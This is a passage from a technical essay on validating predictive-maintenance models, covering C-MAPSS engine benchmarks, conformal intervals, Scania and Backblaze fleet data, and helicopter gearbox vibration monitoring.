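and a lower total is better.

| Size of the error | Points if early | Points if late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cycles | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 25 cycles | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| 50 cycles | 46 | 147 |
| 100 cycles | 2,190 | 22,025 |

A prediction that is 50 cycles late receives about three times the penalty of one that is 50 cycles early. Because the penalty grows exponentially with the size of the error, a single engine can account for nearly all of the total penalty.

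Suppose one predictor is 10 cycles early on each of 100 engines, and another is exactly right on 99 of them and 100 cycles late on the last. Both have an RMSE of 10. The second looks much better by mean absolute error, which is 1 cycle compared with 10 for the first, but much worse by the score, which is 22,025 points compared with about 116. A reader couldn't detect the one dangerous prediction from either average, and could learn almost nothing about the other 99 engines from the score.

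A bad score doesn't necessarily mean late warnings, either. When Adeel normalised the FD002 readings, the RMSE improved but the score worsened from 12,616 to 13,289. Early predictions accounted for about 95% of both scores and for the whole increase. This is probably partly because predictions are capped at 125 cycles. If an engine has 190 cycles left, the prediction is at least 65 cycles early, and an error of 65 cycles adds 147 points, as much as a prediction 50 cycles late. The change in score is also very uncertain. When Adeel resampled the test engines, its 95% interval ran from an improvement of 2,119 points to a deterioration of 3,706.

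### Whether the warning comes in time

The asymmetric score does not depend on how close the engine is to failure. Predicting 100 cycles when 50 are left receives the same penalty as predicting 55 when 5 are left, although in the first case there is still time for later predictions to correct the error. Two other metrics track the predictions over an engine's life.

The prognostic horizon is how long before failure the predictions become accurate enough to use. Suppose the tester accepts errors of up to 20 cycles, and an engine fails at cycle 200. If the predictions of its remaining life are within 20 cycles of the truth from cycle 140 onward, the horizon is 60 cycles. That is long enough if the airline needs 30 cycles to arrange a replacement.

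Alpha-lambda accuracy is stricter near the end. Lambda (λ) picks a moment between the first prediction and the failure, and alpha (α) sets the permitted error as a share of the true RUL. The prediction passes if

(1 − α) × true RUL ≤ predicted RUL ≤ (1 + α) × true RUL

Suppose predictions start at cycle 100, the engine fails at cycle 200 and α is 0.2. At λ = 0.5, 50 cycles are left and the prediction must be between 40 and 60. At λ = 0.9, 10 cycles are left and the prediction must be between 8 and 12.

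Few early studies used either metric. *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) covers 40 publications, of which two used either metric and ten used the asymmetric score. Both metrics need a series of predictions and the true time of failure. The training engines provide complete series, but researchers must keep any engines they use for scoring out of training. Only about a quarter of the 40 publications used the full training and test sets as NASA intended.

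### Training on one subset and testing on another

Researchers can use the four subsets to study distribution shift one change at a time. In *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, Wang, Ragab and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on each subset and tested it on the other three, giving 12 training and test pairs. They also tried eight domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled sensor data from the new subset to make the model less sensitive to differences between subsets. The table groups the pairs by what changed and shows the average RMSE without adaptation and with CADA, the method with the lowest error overall.

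| Difference between training and test subsets | Pairs | RMSE without adaptation | RMSE with CADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions only | 4 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Fault modes only | 4 | 47.7 | 24.2 |
| Both | 4 | 42.2 | 21.3 |

Wang and colleagues do not report how the models did on new engines from their own training subset, so the full effect of each shift on performance is unclear. Still, a change in fault modes hurt performance much more than a change in operating conditions. One likely reason is that the data include the operating settings, so a researcher can correct for them, but do not label the fault.

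An unseen fault cannot fully explain the errors. The highest RMSE, 60.8, came from training on FD003 and testing on FD001, even though FD003 includes FD001's compressor fault. Training on FD001 and testing on FD003, where the fan fault was new, gave 51.5. The asymmetric scores differed much more, averaging 35,936 points per engine in the first case and 176 in the second. A single prediction 151 cycles too high could produce the larger average across 100 engines. Training engines last about 247 cycles on average in FD003 and 206 in FD001, so a model trained on FD003 may overestimate how long FD001 engines will last.

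CADA reduced that RMSE from 60.8 to 22.5 and the average score to 21. But adaptation can also increase the error. When adapting from FD001 to FD002, CADA raised the RMSE from 17.2 to 23.0, although it improved the score. For one pair of N-CMAPSS subsets, all eight methods gave a higher RMSE than no adaptation. Without failures from the new conditions, an operator cannot tell whether adaptation has reduced the error or increased it.

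C-MAPSS is also an easier test for these methods than a real new fleet would be. The new subset's training engines run to failure, so even without labels its sensor data can include engines close to failure. Wang and colleagues point out that in practice the data from a new fleet come mostly from healthy engines.

These results can't be compared directly with Adeel's. The model trained on FD001 had an RMSE of 17.2 on FD002, while Adeel's model, trained on FD002 itself, had 28.2. Training on a different subset is unlikely to reduce the error, but the studies also used different models and probably different rules for capping the true remaining-life values in the test set.

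### Intervals instead of single numbers

A predictor that gives an RUL of 60 cycles is more useful if the operator knows whether the truth could be 10. Conformal prediction puts an interval around the output of any model, designed to contain the true value with a chosen probability. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, applied it to C-MAPSS. For 90% intervals, the simplest version has four steps:

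1. Set aside some of the run-to-failure engines for calibration, and train the model on the rest.
2. Predict RUL for the calibration data and record the size of each error, ignoring its direction.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new engine, report the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

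With 99 calibration errors, q is the 90th smallest. If that error is 22 cycles, a prediction of 60 becomes an interval from 38 to 82.

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the interval contains the true value. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model produces wide intervals.

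Formally, the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Cycles from one engine are not exchangeable with a cycle from another, because errors on the same engine tend to be similar. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier kept each engine's data on one side of the split, but set aside only 10% of the training data for calibration, which is about ten engines in FD001.

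If a tester takes one error from each of those ten engines, so that the engine is the unit, a 90% interval has to use the largest of the ten errors. A 95% interval would be infinite, because 0.95 × 11 rounds up to 11 and there is no eleventh error. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 engines, and a finite 99.9% interval needs at least 999. So although conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the model, it needs failures as much as any other test does.

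The guarantee is also an average over cases. In *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises* (2026), a study of batteries, intervals with a 90% target covered 90.6% of the pooled data but only 64.2% of the data for the worst cell. Coverage was below 85% for 28% of the cells. A mechanic deciding about one engine would want to know whether coverage for that engine is near the average or far below it.

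### What weighting can restore

An engine with a new fault mode is not exchangeable with the calibration engines. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 methods for producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. When the test data came from the same conditions as the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under severe shift, the 11 methods that always return an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%.

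The basic conformal method did much better than those averages on one of the severe shifts, from FD001 to FD003. It covered 94% of cases when Lawal and colleagues calibrated it on whole engines, and 88% when they calibrated it on individual rows, which allows the same engine to appear in both training and calibration. But because labels are capped at 125 cycles, about half the rows in FD003 have a label of exactly 125 and are probably easy to cover. Average coverage could therefore stay high even if the intervals often missed in the last 25 cycles, when the airline has to act.

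Weighting the calibration cases can restore some of the guarantee lost to a shift. As in importance weighting, cases that resemble the new case count for more, here when choosing q. The full guarantee returns if only the inputs have changed, the old data cover every kind of input, and the tester knows how much more or less common each kind has become. If the tester can only guess at the weights, for instance by favouring recent data, a weaker guarantee remains. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows how to quantify the loss. In its real-data example, the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to it.

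When the new inputs are outside the range of the old data, the old data contain no relevant errors to weight. The weighted method that Lawal and colleagues tested then returns an infinite interval, which gives no usable prediction. This happened in 98% of cases on the five datasets with this kind of shift. An operator can treat an infinite interval as a reason to inspect the machine.

FD003 is a harder case because its sensor readings overlap with those of FD001. The weighted method can find calibration engines with similar readings and return an ordinary-looking interval. But if fan wear changes how long an engine with those readings will last, the calibration engines' errors are the wrong ones to use, however the tester weights them, and the operator could not tell this from the interval.

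### What simulated failures can and cannot establish

C-MAPSS data are cleaner than any a fleet operator could collect: they give the true RUL at every cycle and have no missing logs or mislabelled repairs. Researchers can change the fault modes while keeping the operating conditions fixed, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison, or deliberately hide information. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, used fragments of C-MAPSS records to test a method that learns from incomplete histories. The method did better than ordinary training on complete records, especially when complete records were scarce. With real censored data, they could not have checked the predictions for engines whose failures were not observed.

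Every training engine in C-MAPSS fails, whereas airlines remove most real engines from service before they fail. A predictor trained on these data only has to learn when an engine will fail, not whether it will. The benchmark therefore gives little idea of how many false alarms the predictor would raise in a fleet where almost every machine stays healthy over the prediction period.

Simulating more engines could lower the upper bound on a predictor's miss rate, but only for engines whose compressor or fan wears out along an exponential curve. The bound would not cover bird strikes or cracked blades. A predictor's failure in simulation is more informative than its success, because if it cannot handle a different mix of two gradual faults on the same engine model, there is little reason to trust it on a fault that nobody has simulated.

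The simulated engines also never receive any maintenance. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses C-MAPSS to study when to overhaul engines, and has to assume the effect of an overhaul because the data contain none. The lack of maintenance data can also distort an ordinary RUL predictor. In Adeel's FD002 model without normalisation, the number of cycles flown influenced the predictions more than any sensor did, shifting them by 21 cycles on average. That number is a good guide to wear if nobody repairs the engine. After an overhaul, the count may keep rising although the compressor is almost new, so a predictor that relies on it would underestimate the engine's remaining life, and no test on C-MAPSS could reveal the error.

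## Trucks and hard drives in everyday service

In a working fleet, unlike in C-MAPSS, most machines' records end before a failure, and mechanics replace parts in the meantime. Two well-known public datasets on such fleets come from Scania, a Swedish truck maker, and Backblaze, a US cloud storage company.

### How often trucks and disks fail

Scania released its first dataset for a 2016 competition. The task was to detect faults in the air pressure system, which supplies compressed air for braking and changing gear. The training data have 60,000 records, including 1,000 from trucks with such a fault, and the test data have 16,000, including 375. The remaining records come from trucks with a fault in some other component, not from healthy trucks, so the test set's base rate of 2.3% is not the rate in Scania's fleet.

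In 2024, Scania released a newer dataset that tracks one unnamed engine component, "Component X", over time. Of the 23,550 trucks in its training data, 2,272 (9.6%) needed a repair to the component during the study. Nobody knows when the component would have failed in the other 21,278.

Backblaze publishes a daily record for every disk. It gives the model, whether the disk failed that day, and readings from SMART, the monitoring system built into the disk. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, counted 31,881 failures among 504,624 disks over 13 years. The latest quarterly figures come from Doyle (2026), in *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*: 1,498 of 354,415 disks failed between April and June 2026. Backblaze converts such counts to an annual rate by dividing by the number of days that all the disks ran, and multiplying by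 365:

1,498 / 31,553,350 × 365 = 1.73%

Backblaze reported a lower rate, 1.36%, for the whole of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report* gives that year's total as 4,317 failures. At the 2026 rate, about 0.14% of disks fail in any 30 days, so the base rate for a predictor with a 30-day horizon is nearly the same as in the fleet of 10,000 machines described at the start.

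Failure rates for individual models in Doyle's figures ranged from 0% to 9.33%, but some models had few disks. One model with 239 disks had no failures in 21,499 disk-days. By the rule of three, its true annual failure rate could still be as high as 3 / 21,499 × 365, or 5.1%, about three times the fleet average.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Scania's 2016 competition ranked entries by cost. A needless check at a workshop cost 10 points, and a missed fault, which could leave a truck broken down on the road, cost 500. Correct decisions cost nothing. A predictor that never raised an alarm would miss all 375 faults in the test data, at a cost of 187,500. The winning entry missed 9 faults and raised 542 false alarms, so its cost was

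9 × 500 + 542 × 10 = 9,920

or about 5% of the cost of never raising an alarm. Even flagging every truck would have cost less than flagging none.

If a model gives a truck a probability p of having the fault, the expected cost of staying silent is 500p and the expected cost of an alarm is 10(1 − p). The alarm is cheaper when

p > 10 / (10 + 500) = 2.0%

If a missed fault cost only 100 points, the threshold would rise to 9.1%. If it cost 5,000, the threshold would drop to 0.2%.

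A change in the base rate doesn't move this threshold if the model's probabilities are right for the new fleet, but they usually won't be. A model calibrated on the test data, where 2.3% of trucks have the fault, gives probabilities that are far too high for a fleet where 0.1% do. Correcting the odds for the new base rate means the operator should raise an alarm only when the model's original score is above about 32%.

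The table shows the top three entries under different conditions. The last column keeps each entry's detection and false-alarm rates but assumes that 0.1% of the 16,000 trucks have the fault.

| Policy | False alarms | Missed faults | Cost under the 2016 rules | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if 0.1% have the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 542 | 9 | 9,920 | 6,320 | 5,740 |
| Second place | 490 | 12 | 10,900 | 6,100 | 5,270 |
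| Third place | 398 | 15 | 11,480 | 5,480 | 4,390 |
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 375 | 187,500 | 37,500 | 8,000 |
| Flag every truck | 15,625 | 0 | 156,250 | 156,250 | 159,840 |

Either change reverses the order of the three entries. With a base rate below about 0.07%, the winning entry would cost more than having no predictor. It also led by only 980 points, less than the cost of two missed faults.

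The scoring rules for Component X also take timing into account. The penalty is 7 to 10 points for a needless or early warning and 200 to 500 points for a late or missing one, depending on how close the component is to failure.

### Disks that leave before they fail

Most disks in the Backblaze data have no failure date because they are still running or Backblaze removed them in working order. Siemroth and Park (2026), in *Are There Manufacturer Differences in Hard-Drive Reliability?*, counted 146,943 removals without failure, about 31% of their sample.

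An analyst can neither ignore these retired disks nor treat them as survivors. In a small example, 10 of 100 disks fail in the first year, the operator then retires 40 healthy ones, and 10 of the remaining 50 fail in the second year. Counting the retired disks as survivors gives a two-year risk of 20 out of 100, or 20%, which is too low because they had no chance to fail in the second year. Leaving them out gives 20 out of 60, or 33%, which is too high because it ignores that they survived the first year.

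Survival analysis counts each disk for as long as it was in service. In the example, 90% of disks survive the first year and 80% of those still in service survive the second, so the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and the two-year risk of failure is 28%.

Siemroth and Park used the same idea in a regression. A disk that fails at age t contributes the probability of failing at that age, and a disk removed at age t contributes the probability of lasting longer than t. Their main model, the Cox model, describes the hazard, which is the risk of failing in the next short interval for a disk that has survived so far:

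hazard at age t = baseline hazard at age t × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The x's are properties such as manufacturer, capacity and temperature, and the β's measure their effects. HGST disks failed at about 41% of the rate of Seagate disks, with the other properties held constant.

All of this assumes that a removed disk was no closer to failure than a similar disk that stayed. Backblaze told Siemroth and Park that it replaces old, small disks with larger ones to save space and power, which makes the assumption plausible for many removals, but it does not hold for all of them. In late 2025, after the period covered by their data, an 8-terabyte HGST model reached an annual failure rate of 10.29%. Backblaze suspected that the disks were sensitive to vibration but, given their age, scheduled them for its normal migration to newer hardware. A survival analysis would count any disks removed before failing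 as ordinary healthy retirements, even though their model was failing at several times the usual rate.

### Replacements that hide whether the alarm was right

The problem gets worse when the operator acts on the predictor. If a technician replaces 100 disks because a predictor flagged them, some might have failed within days and others might have lasted for years, but nobody will find out which. The predictor's precision is 100% if the operator records every replacement as a failure, and zero if the operator records them all as healthy retirements. Survival analysis can't determine the true precision either, because no flagged disk stays in service long enough to show how long such disks last.

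The 31,881 failures that Amer and Long counted in Backblaze's records include disks that staff removed because they judged them likely to fail. A predictor trained on these records learns partly to predict what the staff will do. Amer and Long found that adding SMART warnings to a disk's age and model raised the AUROC for failure within a year from 0.64 to 0.73. If the staff relied on the same warnings when deciding which disks to remove, some of that improvement comes from predicting their decisions.

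Other maintenance can distort the counts. One 16-terabyte Toshiba model had an annual failure rate of 16.95% in the third quarter of 2025, which Backblaze linked to routine firmware work with the manufacturer. The rate fell to 4.14% the next quarter. A predictor trained on the earlier quarter could have learned to treat a firmware update as a sign of failure.

An operator can get cleaner evidence by running the predictor for a while before anyone acts on its predictions, or by testing the removed parts. A more direct method is to leave a random share of flagged parts in service and count how many fail. A storage company that keeps redundant copies of its data can do this, but a truck operator could not do it with brakes, nor could a helicopter operator do it with gearboxes that have set off unconfirmed alarms.

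### Training on the past and scoring the future

When fleet data is split at random, a model can be trained on data from June and tested on data from May. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021) studied this in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions*, using Backblaze data from 2015. They replicated two earlier studies that had split the data at random, then compared random splits with splits by time. The models used one week of SMART readings to predict whether a disk would have a sector error (a failure to read or write part of the disk) in the following week. Only 0.07% of the samples were positive.

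The dataset has over 7 million samples from about 41,000 disks, or roughly 170 per disk. A random split therefore puts almost every disk in both the training and test sets, often with data from overlapping weeks. Lyu and colleagues concluded that splitting by time significantly reduces this leakage and is more appropriate.

A test that splits the data by time can still have the same disks in both the training and test sets. This would be a flaw with bearings, but it is acceptable for disks because a storage operator has last month's readings for most of the disks it will monitor next month. The tester should separately score disks that arrive after the training period, since the training data contains no readings from them.

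The labels also have to be the ones available on the training date. *Analysis of Incremental Learning and Windowing to Handle Combined Dataset Shifts*, by Spieß, Reimann and colleagues, describes a case that shows how much this can matter. A large, unnamed truck manufacturer had a powertrain part that was failing under warranty. It had designed a stronger replacement but could supply it for at most half of new trucks. In January 2017, its data scientists trained a classifier on trucks built in 2015 and 2016 to predict, from a truck's configuration alone, which new trucks would need the stronger part.

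| Trucks | Number | Known failures in January 2017 | Known failures in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in 2015 and 2016 (training) | 80,948 | 97 | 7,245 |
| Built in 2017 (test) | 42,260 | not yet built | 4,585 |

When the data scientists trained the classifier, only 1.3% of the failures known by 2022 had happened. The other 7,148 trucks that later failed were in the training data as examples of trucks that do not fail. The classifier flagged 55.9% of the 2017 trucks that had failed by 2022. Giving the stronger part to a random half of the 2017 trucks would have covered 50% of those failures, so the classifier caught about 270 more of the 4,585 failing trucks than random selection would have. A researcher who split the trucks by production year but used the 2022 labels would train on 75 times as many failures as the manufacturer had.

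More recent data would not have solved the problem. The 2016 trucks were more similar to the new ones than the 2015 trucks were, but they had been on the road for only five months on average and had 15 failures in total, compared with 82 for the 2015 trucks. Spieß and colleagues did find a classifier that they estimate would have cut warranty costs by about 13 percentage points, but only after they knew the 2017 trucks' outcomes.

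This test also depended on nobody fully acting on the predictions. It includes only trucks with the weaker part, because only those could fail this way. If every flagged truck had received the stronger part, the data would have included no flagged trucks, and the measured detection rate would have been zero.

Amer and Long tested models on nine successive years, each time fitting them to earlier data and predicting the next year. Their best model for individual disks had an AUROC of 0.74 for failure within a year and 0.83 for failure within 90 days. It also predicted 19% too many failures over the year and 22% too many over the 90 days. The model could therefore help operators decide which disks to watch, but relying on its failure counts could lead them to buy too many spares. These results may be slightly optimistic because Amer and Long also used the nine test years while developing their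 models.

### New models and the effective number of failures

Operators can add a new disk model to a fleet faster than it accumulates enough failures to validate a predictor. Backblaze had 1,201 disks of its first 26-terabyte model at the end of 2025 and 7,212 by the end of June 2026, when their average age was 3.4 months. In Doyle's figures, 12 of them failed in the second quarter. If a predictor had caught all 1,498 failures in the fleet that quarter, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.2% overall but 22% for the new model. All 12 failures were also in young disks, so they provide no evidence of how the model wears out.

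Older disk models are an imperfect substitute. Amer and Long found that accounting for differences between disk models improved forecasts about 4.3 times as much as refining the shape of the lifetime curve. But when they gave each model its own wear pattern, their typical forecasts, summed over the test periods, exceeded actual failures by 50% to 73%. Forecasts that used one wear pattern for all models and allowed for good and bad years were 4% too low. With so few failures at high ages, a curve fitted to one model can easily be wrong.

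Importance weighting offers another way to use old failures, but extreme weights leave little evidence behind. Suppose a test has ten failures, nine from older disk models and one from a new model. In the fleet where the operator will use the predictor, the new model is expected to account for 20 of every 29 failures. The tester then gives each old-model failure a weight of 1 and the new-model failure a weight of 20. The effective number of failures is

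(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 29² / (9 × 1² + 20²) = 841 / 409 ≈ 2

If the predictor catches all ten failures, its weighted detection rate is 100%. If it misses only the one from the new model, the rate drops to 9/29, or 31%. With an effective sample size of two, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 78%, compared with 26% for ten equally weighted failures. A weighted score can therefore be correct on average but almost useless in a particular test, so testers should report the effective sample size with it.

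Equal weights can also overstate the evidence when failures share a cause. The 8-terabyte HGST disks that Backblaze suspected were sensitive to vibration were all in the same part of one data centre. Amer and Long measured the effect of shared causes across the fleet. They forecast the number of failures for each disk model in each year, and their 95% ranges contained the actual number only 44% of the time when the forecasts left out year-to-year variation. Allowing for good and bad years, both for the whole fleet and for individual models, raised that share to 92%.

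### Adapting a predictor to another machine

A developer can adapt the model instead of reweighting the test. Benamirouche and colleagues did this for their ten simulated refrigerators, which differed in their sensors, surroundings and use. They first trained a common model on 17 others from the same family. To handle missing sensors, they paired each reading with a marker showing whether the sensor exists and is working. They then re-estimated the model's last layer for each new refrigerator, with a penalty for moving far from the common model's settings.

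| | Common model | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, out of 59 | 36 | 54 |
| False alerts | 24 | 13 |
| Average warning time | 133 hours | 101 hours |

The improvement is large, but it is unclear how much of it an operator would see. Benamirouche and colleagues adapted the model using labelled data from each new refrigerator, including failures, and do not describe keeping this data separate from the data used for scoring, so the adapted model may have trained on some of the failures it then detected. They also chose the alarm thresholds for each refrigerator that gave the best results. The common model's 61% detection rate is closer to what an operator could expect on a machine that has never failed, although it also benefited from the choice of thresholds. The results do not show whether the method would work on another type of equipment.

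### Drift alarms and healthy changes

After deployment, an operator can retrain the predictor regularly or only when the data appear to have changed. *Improving the Reliability of Failure Prediction Models through Concept Drift Monitoring* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) compared these strategies on Backblaze disks and on computing jobs at Google and Alibaba. Its drift detectors use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of new inputs with that of the training inputs and needs no failure labels. The table shows the AUROC for each strategy, using the drift detector that monitored only the inputs most important to the model.

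| Data | Never retrained | Retrained every period | Retrained after drift alarms | Labels needed, compared with retraining every period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze disks | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 72% |
| Google jobs | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 84% |
| Alibaba jobs | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 35% |

Waiting for alarms preserved most of the benefit with fewer labels, but the choice of detector mattered. One that monitored all the inputs raised an alarm every month on the disk data and never on the Alibaba data, where the model stayed at 0.58. Detectors of this kind cannot register a change in how readings relate to failures if the readings themselves look the same.

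A drift alarm also doesn't show whether the change is harmless. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, give an example from cold rolling, in which rollers press steel strip to the required thickness. Their data came from a simulator based on a real mill. The first 8,000 readings were from the mill's main product, followed by 500 from each of three other products and 500 from a failing bearing. They trained four standard anomaly detectors on the main product, and all four tended to flag the new products as well as the bearing failure, because the new products also changed the motor currents and torques.

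Automatic retraining is risky in this situation, since the model may learn to treat the failing bearing as normal. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues therefore added a human decision. Their method has three steps:

1. A detector looks for points where the distribution of the readings changes.
2. After each change, the anomaly model adapts to small batches of labelled new data.
3. An operator looks at how much each sensor contributes to the adapted model's output, and decides whether the change is a new product or a fault.

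The first step detected all four changes within 50 readings but could not distinguish them. In the third step, the contributions of current and torque at the damaged part of the mill shifted clearly during the bearing failure, and much less for the new products. When Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues tried to automate this check, it also flagged torque at two undamaged parts of the mill. The operator's judgement is therefore still essential, and one simulated failure is not enough to estimate how often that judgement would be right.

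## Helicopter gearboxes where a missed fault can kill

Telling a fault from a harmless change matters even more in a helicopter, where a single main gearbox carries the engines' power to the rotor. North Sea operators have therefore used health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) since the early 1990s. These systems include vibration health monitoring, in which sensors on the gearboxes record vibration in flight and software checks the readings for signs that a gear, shaft or bearing is deteriorating.

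In 2002, after a warning of metal in the oil, mechanics removed the main gearbox of a Super Puma, a helicopter that carries workers to oil platforms. They found a large crack in the bevel pinion, one of the gears between the engines and the rotor. Such a crack normally sheds no metal, and the warning came only because a second crack happened to release a fragment. Several vibration readings had changed as the large crack grew, but none set off an alert.

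The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) then commissioned GE Aviation to develop a better detector, with Bristow Helicopters as its partner. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes the work, which ran from 2004 to 2009 and included two trials on Bristow's Super Pumas.

### Learning from normal data alone

GE Aviation could not train the detector on examples of faults. Gearbox faults are rare, and one type of fault can produce different symptoms in different gearboxes, so it is hard to say how many examples would be enough. Healthy readings are plentiful, so the detector models normal vibration and flags readings that do not fit, an approach called anomaly detection. In principle, it can flag a fault nobody has seen before, as long as the fault changes the readings.

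The readings are condition indicators, which are numbers computed from the raw vibration signal. A sensor picks up vibration from many gears and shafts at once, so the HUMS isolates one shaft by cutting the signal into pieces one revolution long and averaging them. Vibration in step with that shaft remains, and most of the rest cancels out. One indicator measures the strength of vibration at the shaft's rotation frequency, and it rises when the shaft is out of balance. Another measures the strength at the frequency at which the gear teeth mesh. A third measures sudden jolts, which a cracked tooth can cause.

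The old system missed the fault in the bevel pinion because it compared indicators with thresholds one at a time. Several indicators were drifting, but none was extreme for the fleet.

GE Aviation first removed impossible values and spikes lasting one or two readings. It then built two kinds of model. An absolute model uses the filtered indicators directly, so it can flag a gearbox that vibrates unusually compared with the fleet. A trend model subtracts the median of a gearbox's readings so far from each new reading, so it responds to changes within that gearbox. Most components had four models, one of each kind for a set of eight indicators and one of each kind for a set of two. In total, there were 136 models for 35 components.

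Each model is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters. If x is a set of indicator values, the model estimates how common such values are as

p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + w_K N_K(x)

where each N is one cluster and the weights w add up to 1. The detector's output, the fitness score, is the logarithm of p(x). A low score means that the combination of readings is unusual.

A combined score can work better than separate thresholds. In a simple case with one cluster and independent indicators, a reading z standard deviations from the mean lowers the score by z²/2. Three indicators that are each 2 standard deviations out lower it by 6, as much as a single indicator about 3.5 standard deviations out, though none of the three would cross a separate threshold of 3 standard deviations. The advantage is smaller when indicators are correlated. Two of the eight indicators had a correlation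 of 0.97 for the bevel pinion, so a change in both is little more evidence than a change in one. GE Aviation later allowed the clusters to tilt to account for such correlations.

### Removing bad data and setting the alarm

Bristow's old data included readings from faulty sensors and possibly from damaged gears that nobody had noticed, with no labels to separate them from healthy readings. A mixture fitted to all the data would therefore fit the bad readings too. To remove them, GE Aviation fitted more clusters than the data seemed to need and deleted those that represented only a few gearboxes, since normal behaviour should recur across the fleet. A tuning parameter controlled how much data to delete, normally 1% or 2%, but GE Aviation used 8% for Bristow's fleet because sensor problems were so common.

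This procedure may raise alarms for a healthy gearbox with unusual vibration, and it may treat a fault that affects much of the fleet as normal.

To set the alarm threshold, GE Aviation trimmed the most extreme fitness scores and fitted a generalised extreme value distribution to the rest, using a branch of statistics that also appears in forecasts of rare language model behaviour. It typically put the threshold at the point that 99.5% of the fitted distribution does not reach. An alert required three of the last four readings to be beyond the threshold. If healthy readings crossed it independently 0.5% of the time, the chance of an alert from any four readings would be

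4 × 0.005³ × 0.995 + 0.005⁴ ≈ 0.0000005

or about one in two million. But successive readings are not independent. A damaged sensor cable can affect every reading until someone repairs it, so the rule filters out brief glitches but not lasting sensor faults.

### One known crack

The key test was the 2002 crack. The eight-indicator trend model flagged it about 40 flying hours before mechanics removed the gearbox. The absolute model also crossed its threshold before the removal, but only for a few readings.

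GE Aviation kept the cracked gearbox for validation and trained the main gearbox models on 60 others. This rules out the leakage found in many bearing studies. But the test was not blind, because the crack was a main reason for the project and GE Aviation knew which gearbox the detector had to catch. Developers are likely to keep working on a method until it passes a test like that, even if they don't deliberately tune it.

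GE Aviation also reused the data from this crack. It tested the models it rebuilt for the second trial on the same gearbox, and the absolute model now gave about 40 hours of warning as well. It then used the data to demonstrate a new alarm scale, a display of which indicators had caused an alarm, and a method for ranking alarms by importance. All of these results come from a single failure, and by the exact formula behind the rule of three, a model that catches one fault out of one could still have a miss rate as high as 95%, at 95% confidence.

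The warning time may have been longer than 40 hours. Mechanics removed the gearbox because of a fragment found by luck, and nobody knows how much longer it would have lasted.

The detector's score alone did not separate the cracked bevel pinion from six others. Five of those had very low trend scores that pointed to sensor problems, and the sixth was in alert because of maintenance work. GE Aviation distinguished the cracked gear because its score had been high and stable, then fell quickly. Its analysts already knew that this gear was cracked, so their judgement is weaker evidence than if they had made it in advance. Telling cracks from sensor problems matters in practice, because an operator had once rejected one of the gearboxes with an apparent sensor problem when its HUMS expert was not available to interpret the readings.

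### Faults made on purpose

Engineers can obtain more known faults by damaging gearboxes deliberately, which is called seeding faults. The CAA funded two programmes in which Westland and Eurocopter tested main gearboxes with seeded faults on rigs. A 1999 study by Harrison and Baines then used seeded-fault data to test machine learning methods that need no fault labels, with promising results.

The CAA learned from these tests that different defects affected different indicators, and that some made an indicator fall instead of rise. An alarm triggered only by high values would miss those falls, but the fitness score drops whether an indicator rises or falls.

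But the CAA explains that the 1999 study was much easier than monitoring a fleet. The researchers knew which readings came from before the damage, so they could build a clean model of normal vibration. Each of the two tests used one gearbox, with several sensors covering the gear in question. In service, most gears have only one sensor, and readings also vary with the flight, how the gearbox was assembled and the condition of the instruments. The researchers also knew that a fault was present, so they could reasonably attribute a trend in the readings to it.

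Testing with a seeded fault can show that a certain kind of damage changes the readings. But it gives little idea of how many false alarms a fleet would produce, and the detection rate may not carry over to damage that develops naturally. Tests with failures planted in AI models have the same problem.

### Two trials on a working fleet

In a shadow trial, a new predictor runs on live data while the existing system stays in use. Bristow ran shadow trials of the new detector in 2006 and 2008. The trials did not fully isolate the new detector, because Bristow's engineers saw its alerts and sometimes acted on them.

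| | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the old system | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from the new detector | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| New detector's alerts per 100 flying hours | 14.9 | 13.6 |

The new detector monitored 35 components and the old system 32, so the two produced almost the same number of alerts per component in 2006. The alert totals reflect workload better than the number of separate problems. A few aircraft produced most of the new detector's alerts, and some alerts lasted a long time because a sensor fault persisted.

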